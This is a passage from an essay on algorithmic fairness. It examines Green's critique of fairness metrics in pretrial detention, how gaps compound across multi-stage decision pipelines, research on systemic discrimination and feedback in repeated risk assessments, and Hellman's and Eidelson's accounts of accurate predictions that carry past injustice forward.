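The perfect model makes no mistakes in either group, so it satisfies both separation and sufficiency. The court still detains 50% of one group and 20% of the other. In this example, the imperfect model happened to flag these same percentages, so perfecting it removes every violation of the two criteria without changing the gap in detention.

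Green concludes that even the best result formal algorithmic fairness can offer would perpetuate racial inequality. The court would in effect punish Black communities for having lived under conditions that unjustly raised their risk, while appearing fair. Green grants that a perfect tool might help low-risk Black defendants whom a judge would otherwise stereotype as dangerous. He could have made more of this benefit, since in the example 280 people who would not have reoffended go free because the model improved, including 200 from the worse-off group.

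The test also challenges only some fairness metrics. Demographic parity is another criterion for judging a single decision, and the perfect model fails it. But demographic parity is a poor guide for the court. The court could equalise detention rates by detaining 300 more people in the second group, none of whom would reoffend, or by releasing 300 people in the first group, all of whom would. It would not have to consider why the groups differ or whether jail is the right response to risk.

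The numbers alone don't show whether the remaining gap is itself unfair or accurately reflects an unfairness that arose somewhere else. If the first group were defendants aged twenty and the second were defendants aged sixty, the table could look the same, and few people would conclude that society oppresses the young. The gap supports a charge of injustice only together with an account of how it came about. Green supplies one for race in the United States, and an opponent would have to dispute that account more than the arithmetic.

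Even on that account, the prediction is separate from the detention. Suppose a city used the same perfect model to decide who gets a caseworker, help with rent and a place on a training course. It would again flag 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, but the group with the greater disadvantage would now get more of the help. Hardly anyone would call that unfair to the first group. The predictions are the same in both cases, so if the court's use of them is unjust, the injustice must lie partly in responding to risk with jail. To this extent, the model's defender is right that it only describes an existing inequality, but Green is right that the court worsens it, because detention causes job losses and makes convictions more likely in a group that already has too many of both.

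Narayanan instead imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, and asks whether it would then be just to jail people for crimes they have not committed. If both groups in the table had a base rate of 50%, a perfect model would detain 500 people in each, and anyone who objects to preventive detention as such would still object. Some objections to risk tools are therefore about how a state treats every defendant, and comparing groups will not reveal that problem.

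### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green takes his remedies from writers who faced similar dilemmas. The legal scholar Martha Minow described one that arises whenever an institution deals with people who differ. If it treats everyone the same, it may lock in the effects of earlier disadvantage. If it gives some people special treatment, it may mark them as inferior. Minow and Anderson both responded by looking at the social relations that turn a difference into a disadvantage. Green calls this the relational response: reduce the disparities that feed into the decision. His structural response, which he draws from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, is to reduce how much depends on the decision. (Young's use of "structural" is wider and would cover both.)

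In US college admissions, the familiar dispute is between a uniform academic standard and affirmative action. A relational response would distribute school resources more equally and broaden what counts as academic achievement beyond the skills that dominant groups tend to promote. As the racial gap in achievement shrank, an admissions office would have less reason to choose between the two policies. A structural response would create more ways to reach a comfortable and fulfilling life without a degree, so that a rejection would harm the applicant less.

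For pretrial detention, Green's relational proposals include decriminalising conduct that legislators made criminal in order to subjugate minorities, and improving access to education, welfare and affordable housing. He cites research that has linked all three kinds of access to lower crime. Such policies narrow the gap in crime between groups only if crime falls further in the group where it is higher.

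Green's structural proposals start with detaining fewer people. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and according to Green they saw no increase in reoffending. Courts can also give defendants judged high-risk social and material support, which has improved defendants' well-being and reduced reoffending in some US programmes. Detaining fewer people may harm public safety less than it seems. Green cites a study by Will Dobbie and colleagues which found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect.

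Chouldechova's penalty calculation, which multiplies the difference in false positive rates by the extra penalty for a high-risk label, shows how the two remedies work together. With the imperfect model, the false positive rates are 40% and 10%. If a label means thirty extra days in jail, the average gap between the groups among people who will not reoffend is nine days. Relational reform can reduce the difference in false positive rates. If the first group's base rate fell from 50% to 35% and the model stayed as reliable as before, that group's false positive rate would fall to about 22% and the gap to about three and a half days. The gap also shrinks when structural reform reduces the penalty. If a label meant five extra days instead of thirty, the gap would be one and a half days, even with base rates unchanged.

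Even partly reducing the base-rate gap is therefore worthwhile. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) generalizes this point, proving that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair and that the more base rates differ, the more fairness a designer must give up to keep the same predictive power.

Green still sees a use for algorithms, but he argues that reformers should first ask whether the disparities in their data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decisions make it worse. If the answer to both questions is no, he accepts the usual fairness metrics as the right tools. Otherwise, he thinks reformers should choose a reform first and then consider whether an algorithm can support it. Several states already use algorithms to clear criminal records faster, and statistical analysis helped campaigners document how police stop-and-frisk practices affected minorities. A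 risk model can also be used to offer people support instead of detaining them. Green expects that in many cases it will be best to use no algorithm.

### Whether this escapes the impossibility result

Green presents his approach as an escape from the impossibility of fairness, which describes the relational response better than the structural one. Equal base rates are one of the two exceptions the theorem allows, so a society that achieved them would have removed the conflict. Lowering the stakes only reduces the harm the conflict does. With a penalty of five days, the false positive rates in the example are still 40% and 10%, and the court still cannot equalise them without giving something else up.

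Green also overstates what the conflict requires. He writes that it arises when members of an oppressed group are more likely to have an attribute that counts against people, and policy punishes them for having it. But he then adds that without these conditions the conflict might merely be less concerning. The remark, which he puts in parentheses, is accurate because unequal base rates and imperfect prediction are enough to create the conflict, whatever their cause. An insurer that predicts accidents for young and old drivers faces the same conflict without any oppression.

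So part of the argument does change the subject, but Green could reply that this was necessary, and the example of the perfect predictor supports him. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, address the conflict between calibration and separation while still judging a single decision. They replace calibration with a weaker criterion, Spanning, which a tool can satisfy together with separation even outside trivial cases. This may help a designer who wants both kinds of protection. But a perfect predictor meets both criteria, since it satisfies separation and is calibrated, and any calibrated tool satisfies Spanning. A court using one could therefore still detain 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

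A different problem with the relational escape is how long it would take. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, is cautiously optimistic, arguing that fairness which is out of reach today can become feasible over time if people act together to remove the inequalities that feed into local decisions. The obstacles to equal base rates are economic, cultural and institutional, and these can change. No law of logic or nature requires base rates to differ. Sahlgren also suggests that equal base rates are easier to reach within a restricted population than across a whole country.

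Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, welcome the attention to feasibility but doubt how much feasibility can settle. Almost any ideal is achievable if its scope is narrow enough, and a society might reasonably prefer a model that covers more people but tolerates some inequality in base rates. "Feasible over time" could mean next year or the distant future, and the right policy for the meantime depends on which is meant.

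Restricting the population can also hide inequality. If a bank accepted applications only from graduates, it might find that repayment rates were the same in every group. It could then satisfy separation and sufficiency together, although nothing had changed about who gets a degree. The inequality would affect who could apply but would no longer appear in the bank's data. Sahlgren proposes removing inequalities, so he can reject this outcome, but an auditor who saw only the bank's files would have difficulty telling whether an inequality had been removed or the people it affects had been excluded.

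### An official who must decide today

Green's argument is least useful to someone like a judge at a bail hearing, who cannot change how the state funds its schools. He objects that debates about algorithms set up a false choice between a flawed tool and flawed human judgment. The choice often is false for a legislature, but a judge may have no other options.

Erman and colleagues fill part of this gap. They argue that when equal base rates cannot be achieved, a predictive model may still be the most just procedure available, and that only an analysis of the particular case can show whether it is. In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, Sahlgren adapts a method for making this comparison from Amartya Sen's work on justice. Sen argued that people can rank two social arrangements without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like. Similarly, a court can rank the feasible models and its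 existing procedure without requiring any of them to be perfectly fair. Sahlgren also warns anyone with a long-term goal that a correction that helps a group now can harm it later.

Such a comparison sometimes favours the algorithm. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and other researchers in which risk predictions could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A court that used predictions this way would carry out part of Green's structural response through the decision itself. But these gains depend on judges following the predictions, and Green argues that in practice risk tools have not produced the expected increase in releases, largely because judges responded to them in punitive and racially biased ways. He recommends experiments before deployment to see how people use a tool's advice.

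Even someone who controls only the decision can consider its consequences. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan describes, asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, so detention is justified only when a defendant poses an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such defendants. Hypothetical choices are a weak basis for policy, and Narayanan accepts that other methods might give other results. But if the finding is even roughly right, a judge should rarely detain anyone in either group based on a risk score, and can act on that without waiting for social reform.

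Many officials also control more than the individual decision. The head of a pretrial agency may be able to decide what a high-risk label leads to. A welfare office with a fixed budget can spend money on a more accurate model or on helping more people, and Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that helping more people does more good under certain conditions. An employer can recruit more widely without changing its screening software. An official who treats the penalty, the pool of applicants and how the budget is divided as fixed may be falling into the framing trap, even if the fairness criterion is well chosen.

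Green could still object that a better tool makes a bad institution look legitimate and so delays deeper reform, as he argues about risk assessments and preventive detention. Narayanan, who shares many of Green's aims, notes that scholars often assert such effects but that the effects are hard to test. If this one is real, a judge who adopts the best available tool helps today's defendants but does some harm to later ones. Without evidence of how large the effect is, it seems too weak a reason to refuse a tool that would keep people out of jail now.

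For legislators, Green's reply to the charge of utopianism is stronger. Each of his reforms can do some good alone, so they need not all come at once. He suggests choosing among them by asking which are desirable, which would work and which could win enough support. Winning enough support may be the hardest part. Narayanan points out that redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular with the US public, and that algorithmic fairness researchers have mostly avoided trying to change people's minds.

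## How fair steps can add up to an unfair path

Green's proposals concern a single decision and the conditions around it. But people like the loan applicant in the first section face several decisions in a row, and each one affects who reaches the next. Simple arithmetic shows how a large gap between two groups can build up, even if tests of each decision find little or nothing wrong.

### A gap that begins before the decision

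Suppose two groups of 1,000 young people each want a skilled job that requires a training course. The course admits 500 people from the first group and 250 from the second. In both groups, 80% of trainees qualify. All trainees apply for the job, and the employer hires half of the qualified applicants and nobody else.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who want the job | 1,000 | 1,000 |
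| Admitted to training | 500 | 250 |
| Qualified | 400 | 200 |
| Hired | 200 | 100 |
| Share of qualified applicants hired | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the original group hired | 20% | 10% |

The employer meets the equal opportunity criterion, yet members of the second group had half the chance of getting the job. It also meets every other criterion in the first section. It hires 40% of applicants from each group, which satisfies demographic parity. It hires no unqualified applicants and rejects half of the qualified ones in each group, which satisfies separation. Everyone it hires is qualified, as are two thirds of the people it rejects in each group, which satisfies sufficiency. The criteria do not conflict here because the base rate is the same in both groups, with 80% of applicants qualified. The course has removed the inequality from the employer's data, much as lending only to graduates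 would remove it from a bank's data.

Auditing the course as well would help, but perhaps not enough. Its admission rates of 50% and 25% fail the four-fifths rule. But suppose only 500 people in the first group and 250 in the second had learned the mathematics the course requires, and the course admitted exactly those people. It would have made no mistakes, so it too would satisfy separation and sufficiency. The gap would trace back to the schools, and an auditor relying on those two criteria might follow it through several institutions without finding one that failed either.

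### Small gaps that multiply

In the first example, the whole gap comes from one stage, but a gap can also build up from differences that look minor at each stage. Suppose the path to a job has four stages: a selective school, a training course, a licensing exam and the employer's own selection. At each stage, 60% of the remaining candidates from the first group pass, compared with 51% of those from the second. The ratio between the pass rates is 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold.

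| People remaining | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| After the school | 600 | 510 | 0.85 |
| After the course | 360 | 260 | 0.72 |
| After the exam | 216 | 133 | 0.61 |
| After the employer's selection | 130 | 68 | 0.52 |

Overall, 13.0% of the first group and 6.8% of the second get the job. The ratios multiply because each pass rate is a share of the people who reached that stage, so the result requires no assumption about chance. The overall ratio falls below 0.8 after two stages. To keep it at 0.8 over four stages, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.95.

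If a single employer ran all four stages, the problem would show up in its total selection process under the EEOC's guidelines. In this example, a different organisation runs each stage, and each can report a ratio of 0.85. A nine-point gap among the 2,000 people at the first stage is very unlikely to be due to chance, so it could still count as adverse impact despite the 0.85 ratio. But only 349 people reach the employer, and chance could plausibly produce a gap of the same size in a group that small, so the same difference in treatment is harder to detect at later stages.

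### Steps that cancel out, and late stages that mislead

Unequal steps can also add up to an equal path. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a company with 90 applicants from a majority group and 10 from a minority, all equally likely to be qualified. It interviews 20 people and hires two. Minority applicants are three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview but, once interviewed, a third as likely to get the job. The company therefore interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires, on average, 1.8 and 0.2 of them, which gives applicants from both groups a 2% chance of being hired.

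An auditor who looked only at the interviews would wrongly conclude that the process as a whole favours the minority, and one who looked only at the job offers would wrongly conclude the opposite. Still, the five minority interviewees have a legitimate complaint, because each has a 4% chance of the job while other equally qualified interviewees have a 12% chance. They would take little comfort from the fact that other members of their group got interviews more easily. A test of the whole path can therefore miss unfairness that a test of one decision would find.

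Bower and colleagues show that the ratios multiply in this way for qualified people only if both stages judge applicants by the same standard, which here is whether they would do the job well. Recruiters often choose interviewees by another standard, such as the quality of a résumé. Suppose 100 people in each group would do the job well, but 80 in the first group and only 50 in the second have good résumés, because fewer people in the second group had anyone to show them how to write one. The recruiter interviews 60% of the people with good résumés in each group, or 48 and 30 people, and the employer hires half of those, or 24 and 15. Each stage meets the equal opportunity criterion by its own standard, but a capable person had a 24% chance of getting the job in the first group and a 15% chance in the second.

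When an early stage is harsher on one group, a later stage can look biased in that group's favor. Suppose two groups of 1,000 each contain 200 strong candidates and 800 average ones. An early screening lets through all the strong candidates from both groups, but 400 average candidates from the first group and only 100 from the second. The employer then hires 80% of the strong candidates and 40% of the average ones, regardless of group. As a result, it hires about 53% of the candidates who passed the screening from the first group and 67% of those from the second.

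| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates who reach the employer | 200 | 200 |
| Average candidates who reach the employer | 400 | 100 |
| Hired | 320 | 200 |
| Share of applicants hired | 53% | 67% |
| Share of the original group hired | 32% | 20% |

The employer hires a larger share of applicants from the second group, and the ratio of 0.8 only just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Someone who saw only these figures might suspect discrimination against the first group. If the employer responded by favouring that group, it would widen the gap the screening created. Comparing candidates of equal strength would show that the employer treats the groups alike, but it would not show that 300 more candidates of average strength from the first group got the chance to apply.

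### Fairness under composition

In computer science, the problem of composition is whether a system has a property, such as fairness, when each of its parts has it. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study this problem mainly using individual fairness, a criterion that compares people instead of groups. It requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. Similarity depends on the task, so two equally good engineers may differ greatly as customers for baby clothes.

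Their first theorem is about tasks that compete for the same person. Suppose a web page has room for one advertisement. An employer and a seller of household goods can each bid for it, and the seller wins whenever both bid. Ann and Beth are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each of them 60% of the time. The seller bids for Ann 50% of the time and for Beth 20% of the time, because Ann buys more household goods. Ann sees the job advertisement only when the employer bids and the seller does not, so her chance is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Beth's chance is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

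If the seller bids for someone with probability p and the employer bids with probability q, that person sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − p) × q. The employer uses the same q for two equally qualified people, but if their values of p differ, so do their chances of seeing the advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento prove that a conflict like this is possible for any two tasks on which people differ non-trivially. Changing the rule for who wins when both advertisers bid does not remove the possibility. They also cite research by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who found that an advertisement intended to be gender-neutral can reach men and women unequally because other advertisers compete harder for the attention of some groups.

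Dwork and Ilvento also offer a remedy that needs no cooperation between the advertisers. The platform draws one advertiser at random, and only that advertiser decides whether to show its advertisement. If the draw is even, Ann and Beth each see the job advertisement 30% of the time, which makes Beth worse off without helping Ann. The platform could instead draw the employer 80% of the time. Both women would then have a 48% chance of seeing the job advertisement, but the seller would lose four fifths of its previous views.

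Composition can also make group criteria give a false alarm. Suppose two colleges each admit 75% of the qualified applicants in two groups. In one group, every applicant has a 75% chance at each college. In the other, half the applicants are certain to get in and the other half have a 50% chance. If everyone applies to both colleges, and the colleges decide independently, 93.75% of the first group get at least one offer, compared with 87.5% of the second. The group rates were equal at each college and are unequal overall. But the chances of individual applicants have moved closer together, since those who had a 50% chance at one college now have a 75% chance of at least one offer. Dwork and Ilvento regard the violation as a technicality. (Several employers that share one model do not decide independently, so applying to more of them may not help in this way.)

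The college example also shows that someone has to choose which outcome matters. An applicant may care little about any particular college as long as one accepts her, and she may be unable to accept an offer without financial aid. Dwork and Ilvento therefore argue that a fair system should give similar students similar chances of at least one offer they can afford. A college cannot check this from its own admissions records.

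The results are worse for paths on which people drop out between stages. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show that there is then no limit to how unfair the whole path can be, even if it has only two stages and each is fair on its own. In their example, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose two equally able people have the same chance of being hired, but the company always hires one alongside a star and the other alongside weaker colleagues. The promotion rule rewards the best work, but only the person with weaker colleagues can ever be promoted. To prevent such cases, the people who design one stage have to take account of the other. Dwork and colleagues add that this can still leave some flexibility, so the company need not fix its promotion rule before it starts hiring.

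### Measuring what a decision inherits

These theorems show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. To find out how much of a real gap comes from earlier decisions, researchers need to separate that part from discrimination in the decision they are studying. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) developed a method for doing this in *Systemic Discrimination*. The three economists argue that their discipline has mostly measured what they call direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats two people differently because of their group although their files are otherwise identical.

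Total discrimination, in their terms, is the gap in outcomes between members of two groups who were equally qualified when they entered the part of the path under study. Systemic discrimination is that gap minus direct discrimination. It arises because earlier discrimination affects the records used in later decisions. For example, if teachers recommend girls less warmly than equally good boys, an employer who reads the recommendations without regard to gender will still hire fewer girls.

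In their first experiment, they sent automotive companies fictitious job applications with names that employers would associate with either white or Black applicants. Some applicants had no work experience, and others had one earlier job in the same sector and area.

| Share of applications that received a callback | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% |

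The gap is four percentage points for experienced applicants and three times as large for inexperienced ones, which makes it harder for Black applicants to get experience in the first place. A study that sent out only experienced applicants would miss the larger gap. To estimate the combined effect, Bohren and colleagues counted job openings in each area and asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. Their answers averaged 55% for inexperienced applicants and 71% for experienced ones.

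This simplified calculation uses the median area, which had eight openings. If an inexperienced applicant tries all eight, and each employer decides independently, the chance of at least one offer is about 70% for white applicants and 45% for Black applicants. Those are therefore the shares who have experience when they apply for their next job. Each application at that stage has a 20% chance of an offer if the applicant is white and 13% if the applicant is Black. If Black applicants had experience as often as white applicants, but employers still treated them as they do now, their chance would rise to 16%. So about three points of the seven-point gap come from the first round. Using a more detailed method, Bohren and colleagues found that the usual measure of direct discrimination misses nearly half of total discrimination in an area with the median number of openings.

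The size of the systemic share depends partly on how the calculation is done. If the simplified version above used the value employers place on white applicants' experience instead of Black applicants', the first round would account for two of the seven points. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that there are several ways to split the total and that the choice may matter. The share also depends on the local job market. Inherited disadvantage matters most when the number of openings is moderate, because hardly anyone in either group gains experience when there are very few openings, and nearly everyone does when there are very many.

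Nobody in this experiment got a first job and then applied for a second, so the systemic share is an estimate from separate measurements. Bohren and colleagues chose automotive companies because earlier research had found the largest racial gaps there. The experiment is good evidence that an audit of experienced applicants can miss a large part of the gap, but it does not show that half is typical of the whole labour market.

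A second experiment measured the inherited part more directly. Bohren and colleagues gave a language model identical résumés under male and female names and had it write recommendation letters. The letters for men and women differed in ways earlier research had found in letters written by people, such as how often they mentioned leadership. The researchers then asked 296 hiring managers to rate three versions of the candidates: a man with a letter written for a man, a woman with the same letter except for the name and pronouns, and a woman with a letter written for a woman.

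The managers treated a man and a woman about equally when they had the same letter. But when the woman had a letter written for a woman, they rated their likelihood of recommending her for the next stage 0.29 standard deviations lower than for the man. They also expected her pay to be 0.31 standard deviations lower. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from the letters. An auditor who changed only the name on an application would have correctly concluded that the managers do not discriminate against women, but would have missed that the letters lowered women's chances.

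People who know that a file reflects past discrimination do not necessarily correct for it. In an experiment described in an earlier version of the paper by Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), hiring managers rated résumés in which Black applicants had less work experience. Although the researchers had told them that this difference came from discrimination by earlier employers, the managers still rated the Black applicants about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, almost entirely because they had less experience.

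### Repeated assessments of the same person

Criminal courts may score the same person at bail, sentencing and parole, and again after each new arrest. The scores usually take criminal history into account, so the outcome of one assessment can affect the next. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, models this with an urn that starts with one blue ball, for a high-risk label, and one red ball, for a low-risk label. Each assessment is a random draw, after which the ball goes back with k more of the same colour. A high-risk label thus makes another one more likely, as it would if harsher treatment made the defendant lose a job or added to his record.

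The result depends on k. If k is 0.1, one high-risk label raises the chance of another from 50% to 52%. If k is 10, it raises the chance to 92%, while a low-risk label reduces it to 8%. Over many assessments, each person's chance settles at a stable value. These values follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/k. With k at 0.1, more than nine in ten people end up between 30% and 70%. With k at 10, about four in five end up below 10% or above 90%. Everyone was identical at the start, and they differ only in how their first few draws came out.

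Laufer argues that the usual way of validating risk tools cannot detect this. Researchers typically follow released defendants for one or two years and check whether those with higher scores were arrested more often. In the urn model with a large k, a tool would easily pass that test, because people really do have very different chances by the fifth or sixth assessment. The test would not show that earlier labels produced those differences.

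The urn model is better at explaining how identical people come to differ than how groups do. Laufer says that even a very small bias can grow over repeated decisions, but in the model this depends on where the bias enters. If one group starts with a 52% chance of a high-risk label and the other with 50%, the average gap stays at two points however many assessments follow. If every assessment instead adds two points to one group's chance, the gap grows, reaching about five points by the eleventh assessment when k is 1. An auditor looking at any single year might dismiss the two points as noise.

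Laufer calls these results purely theoretical, but in an earlier thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (2019), he looked for feedback in the court records of 6,215 people whom a Philadelphia court sentenced in 2011. Among defendants with similar records and charges, each extra year in the maximum sentence was associated with about 47 more days of new sentences by two years after release (0.129 days for each extra day). Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug offence, the figure was 34 days (0.094 for each extra day).

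This is weak evidence that longer sentences cause later ones. Judges may have given longer sentences to people they had good reason to expect would reoffend, based on facts the court summaries left out, such as juvenile records. The statistical model explains less than 1% of the variation in later sentences in the full sample, and the association fades over longer periods. Black defendants received more new prison time than white defendants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Laufer cites stronger evidence from Michigan, where researchers used the chance assignment of cases to judges and found that a prison sentence raises the probability of later imprisonment by 18 to 19%. Other studies he reviews found little or no effect on reoffending.

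Even if the Philadelphia figures do reflect cause and effect, they suggest fairly mild feedback. An extra year in prison followed by seven more weeks is a serious harm, but it is a long way from a system in which one label makes the next almost certain. Laufer's argument about testing is on firmer ground than his more alarming simulation. A validation study that follows people for two years after one assessment cannot tell whether k is large or small. (It also cannot show how a tool changes a whole population once courts have adopted it, which raises further questions.)

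### Where a path begins

Critics can object that nothing settles how many stages a path has. If an auditor combines the four stages in the second example into two, each has a ratio of 0.72 and fails the four-fifths rule. If the auditor instead splits each of the four into two equal parts, every ratio rises to 0.92, although nobody's chances have changed. This is a good objection to any test that applies a threshold stage by stage, and an organisation could exploit such a test by dividing one exam into several. But the overall ratio is 0.52 however the auditor divides the path, because it depends only on how many people start and how many finish.

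The gap between groups depends on where the path starts. In the training example, the second group is half as likely as the first to get the job if we count everyone who wants it, but equally likely if we count only the trainees. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this problem with three imaginary economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients.

The first of three economists studying cancer screening gives doctors identical files for Black and white patients and finds that they recommend screening slightly more often for the Black patients. The second has patients give identical medical histories to the nurse who prepares the file. Doctors now recommend screening slightly more often for white patients, because nurses describe their histories in more serious terms and doctors only partly correct for this. The third compares patients who have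 the same cancer status and finds that doctors recommend screening far more often for white patients. Black patients are less likely to know whether their parents had cancer, since their families have had less contact with doctors. All three economists measured correctly, but an audit of the doctors alone would have suggested that white patients were at a disadvantage.

Bohren and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose a starting point and say what it is. Tests of a single decision also have a starting point, the moment a file reaches the decision-maker. The equal opportunity criterion, for example, compares people who are already qualified and leaves out how they became qualified. The objection that a finding of unfairness only reflects the choice of starting point therefore applies to both approaches, and is no reason to prefer a test of one decision. The need to choose is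 still a reason to distrust any single figure for the unfairness of a path.

The purpose of an assessment sometimes suggests where to begin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court considered a company's requirement that employees have a high school diploma to transfer between jobs. Black and white employees with the same education had the same right to transfer, so there was no direct discrimination. But the Court found that the diploma had nothing to do with ability to do the jobs. As Bohren and colleagues interpret the case, the right comparison was between workers who could do the job equally well, which brings discrimination in schools into the assessment.

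Measuring a gap from birth fits the idea of life chances and may seem the least arbitrary choice, because nobody has yet chosen or earned anything. The gap then reflects everything that happens afterwards, including differences in what people want. Bohren and colleagues mention workers who choose a job with flexible hours because of the expectations they were raised with as men or women. Researchers disagree about whether to count the resulting pay gap as discrimination. Starting later leaves out some injustice but makes it easier to identify who could have acted differently.

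Auditors can measure the same path from several starting points to see where a gap arises. In the training example, the ratio is 1 among the trainees and 0.5 among everyone who wanted the job, so the gap must arise at or before admission to the course. To judge whether the gap is unjust, auditors would still have to find out why the course admitted half as many people from the second group.

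## When accurate predictions carry past injustice forward

A training course may admit fewer people from one group because its entrance test underrates them. It may also admit fewer because the test accurately measures their knowledge of mathematics, which is weaker after years in schools that could not afford a specialist teacher. A more accurate test would fix the first problem, but it would not make up for the missing teachers.

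### Two ways for injustice to enter data

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice whose effects the data record correctly. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on past performance reviews, and the managers who wrote them rated women lower than equally good men. The data are inaccurate because the women are better employees than their ratings indicate. But if racial discrimination has kept many Black workers in low-paid jobs, a lender's record of their incomes is correct, and its prediction that they will have more trouble repaying may be correct too. Hellman thinks that scholars have concentrated on inaccurate data. She expects that problem to shrink as organisations get better at collecting data, which would leave the injustice in accurate data untouched.

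Mayson (2019), also a legal scholar, makes a similar distinction for criminal justice in *Bias In, Bias Out*, between distorted data and real differences in how often groups commit a particular crime. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often, so a tool that predicts arrests will overstate Black defendants' risk of offending. An example of a real difference is that white men commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime. They do so because they hold so many of the senior jobs in finance, which suggests that a real difference in crime rates need not reflect anything innate. Mayson takes no position on whether the racial gap in arrests for violent crime in Broward County reflects a difference in offending.

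Mayson's central claim is that all prediction mirrors the past, because it assumes that past patterns will continue unless somebody intervenes. If an outcome has been more common in one group, accurate predictions will include it more often for that group. This applies to a judge's hunch as much as to a risk score, so Mayson thinks that courts that abandon algorithms will still base their predictions on the past, only less transparently. Hiding a real difference from the tool does not help much either. The tool would miss more crimes in the group that commits more of them, and because most crime occurs within racial groups, many of the victims would come from the same communities.

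A predictive tool, however, reflects only the outcomes its designer chooses to predict. A tool that predicted high-stakes financial crime would flag a disproportionate number of white men. A correct prediction also harms nobody until someone acts on it. Mayson wants courts to respond to risk with support where they can, and not to use coercion when they cannot measure a risk without racial distortion. Her argument leaves open why it might be wrong to refuse someone a job or a loan because of an accurate prediction.

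### Eidelson on patterned inequality

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, offers an explanation that rests on two premises:

1. When inequality follows visible social identities such as race or gender, the pattern causes serious harms that equally large inequality would not cause without it.
2. Accurate selection on merit reproduces the pattern and often strengthens it.

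There is therefore a strong reason to limit such selection, even if everyone is judged accurately. Eidelson uses "merit" to mean whatever qualities serve the purpose of a position, such as skill at the job.

Two hypothetical countries illustrate the first premise. A fifth of the people in each are poor, but the poor in the first country look and sound like everyone else, while most of the poor in the second belong to one racial group. Employers in the second country cannot easily observe an applicant's skill, so they use race as a clue, and it is informative. Members of the group who expect to be rejected have less reason to pay for training, so fewer of them train, which makes the employers' stereotype more accurate.

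Social isolation adds to the harm. Where neighbourhoods and friendships are divided by race, someone who fails to get a job also cannot recommend a cousin or neighbour for one, and disadvantage builds up in places with little legal work. Stigma then leads other people to interpret ambiguous behaviour by members of the group in the worst light and to see the group's troubles as normal or deserved. Eidelson points to how differently Americans responded to crack cocaine in Black communities and to opioids in white ones.

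Eidelson builds this premise mainly on race in the United States and acknowledges that other identities work somewhat differently. Women are much less isolated from men than Black Americans are from white Americans, and families do not pass on gender as they do race. Stereotypes about women's work can still be self-fulfilling. Anyone who relies on the premise therefore has to show which of these harms a particular pattern causes.

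The second premise is easier to defend. Worse schools and fewer contacts would hardly be disadvantages if they left people just as well qualified. Eidelson imagines a selector who knows exactly who will perform best. Like Green's perfect predictor, this selector makes no mistakes, yet most of the people selected still come from the advantaged group.

Real predictions make the pattern worse. Suppose the 200 best performers among the applicants for a graduate scheme include 150 people from an advantaged group and 50 from a disadvantaged one. A selector who could foresee everyone's performance would give the disadvantaged group a quarter of 200 places. A model has to rely on signs of promise, such as a well-known college or an unbroken career. If 120 of the 150 show these signs but only 20 of the 50 do, the disadvantaged group makes up just a seventh of the best performers the model can recognise.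 In Eidelson's terms, talented people from a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other high performers, so their success would be more surprising.

This objection is about the future of a whole society, not about whether the selector wrongs the people it rejects. Eidelson accepts that it therefore gives no reason to help someone who is just as badly off but whose success would not change the pattern. Eidelson also accepts that the pattern's history does not matter to the argument, because a pattern that had arisen innocently would do the same harm.

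The argument also depends on whether changing the selection would weaken the pattern. Suppose a bank relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages, and many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes. They may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Eidelson would then favour the stricter criteria, despite the greater disparity in lending.

### Hellman on compounding injustice

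Hellman argues that a person can have a complaint of her own when an accurate prediction disadvantages her. Her main example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Women with this history are more likely to die in the coming year, even if they have left the abuser, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more. Although the insurer did not abuse her, it uses the abuse as its reason for charging her more, and so adds a financial harm to the physical and emotional ones.

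Hellman calls this compounding injustice. A decision-maker compounds an earlier injustice by making its victim worse off and treating the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason to do so. Eidelson recounts another of her examples to show why the reason matters. An entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. The new shop adds to the harm the robbery did, but in Hellman's view the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the competitor's resulting difficulties were a reason for opening.

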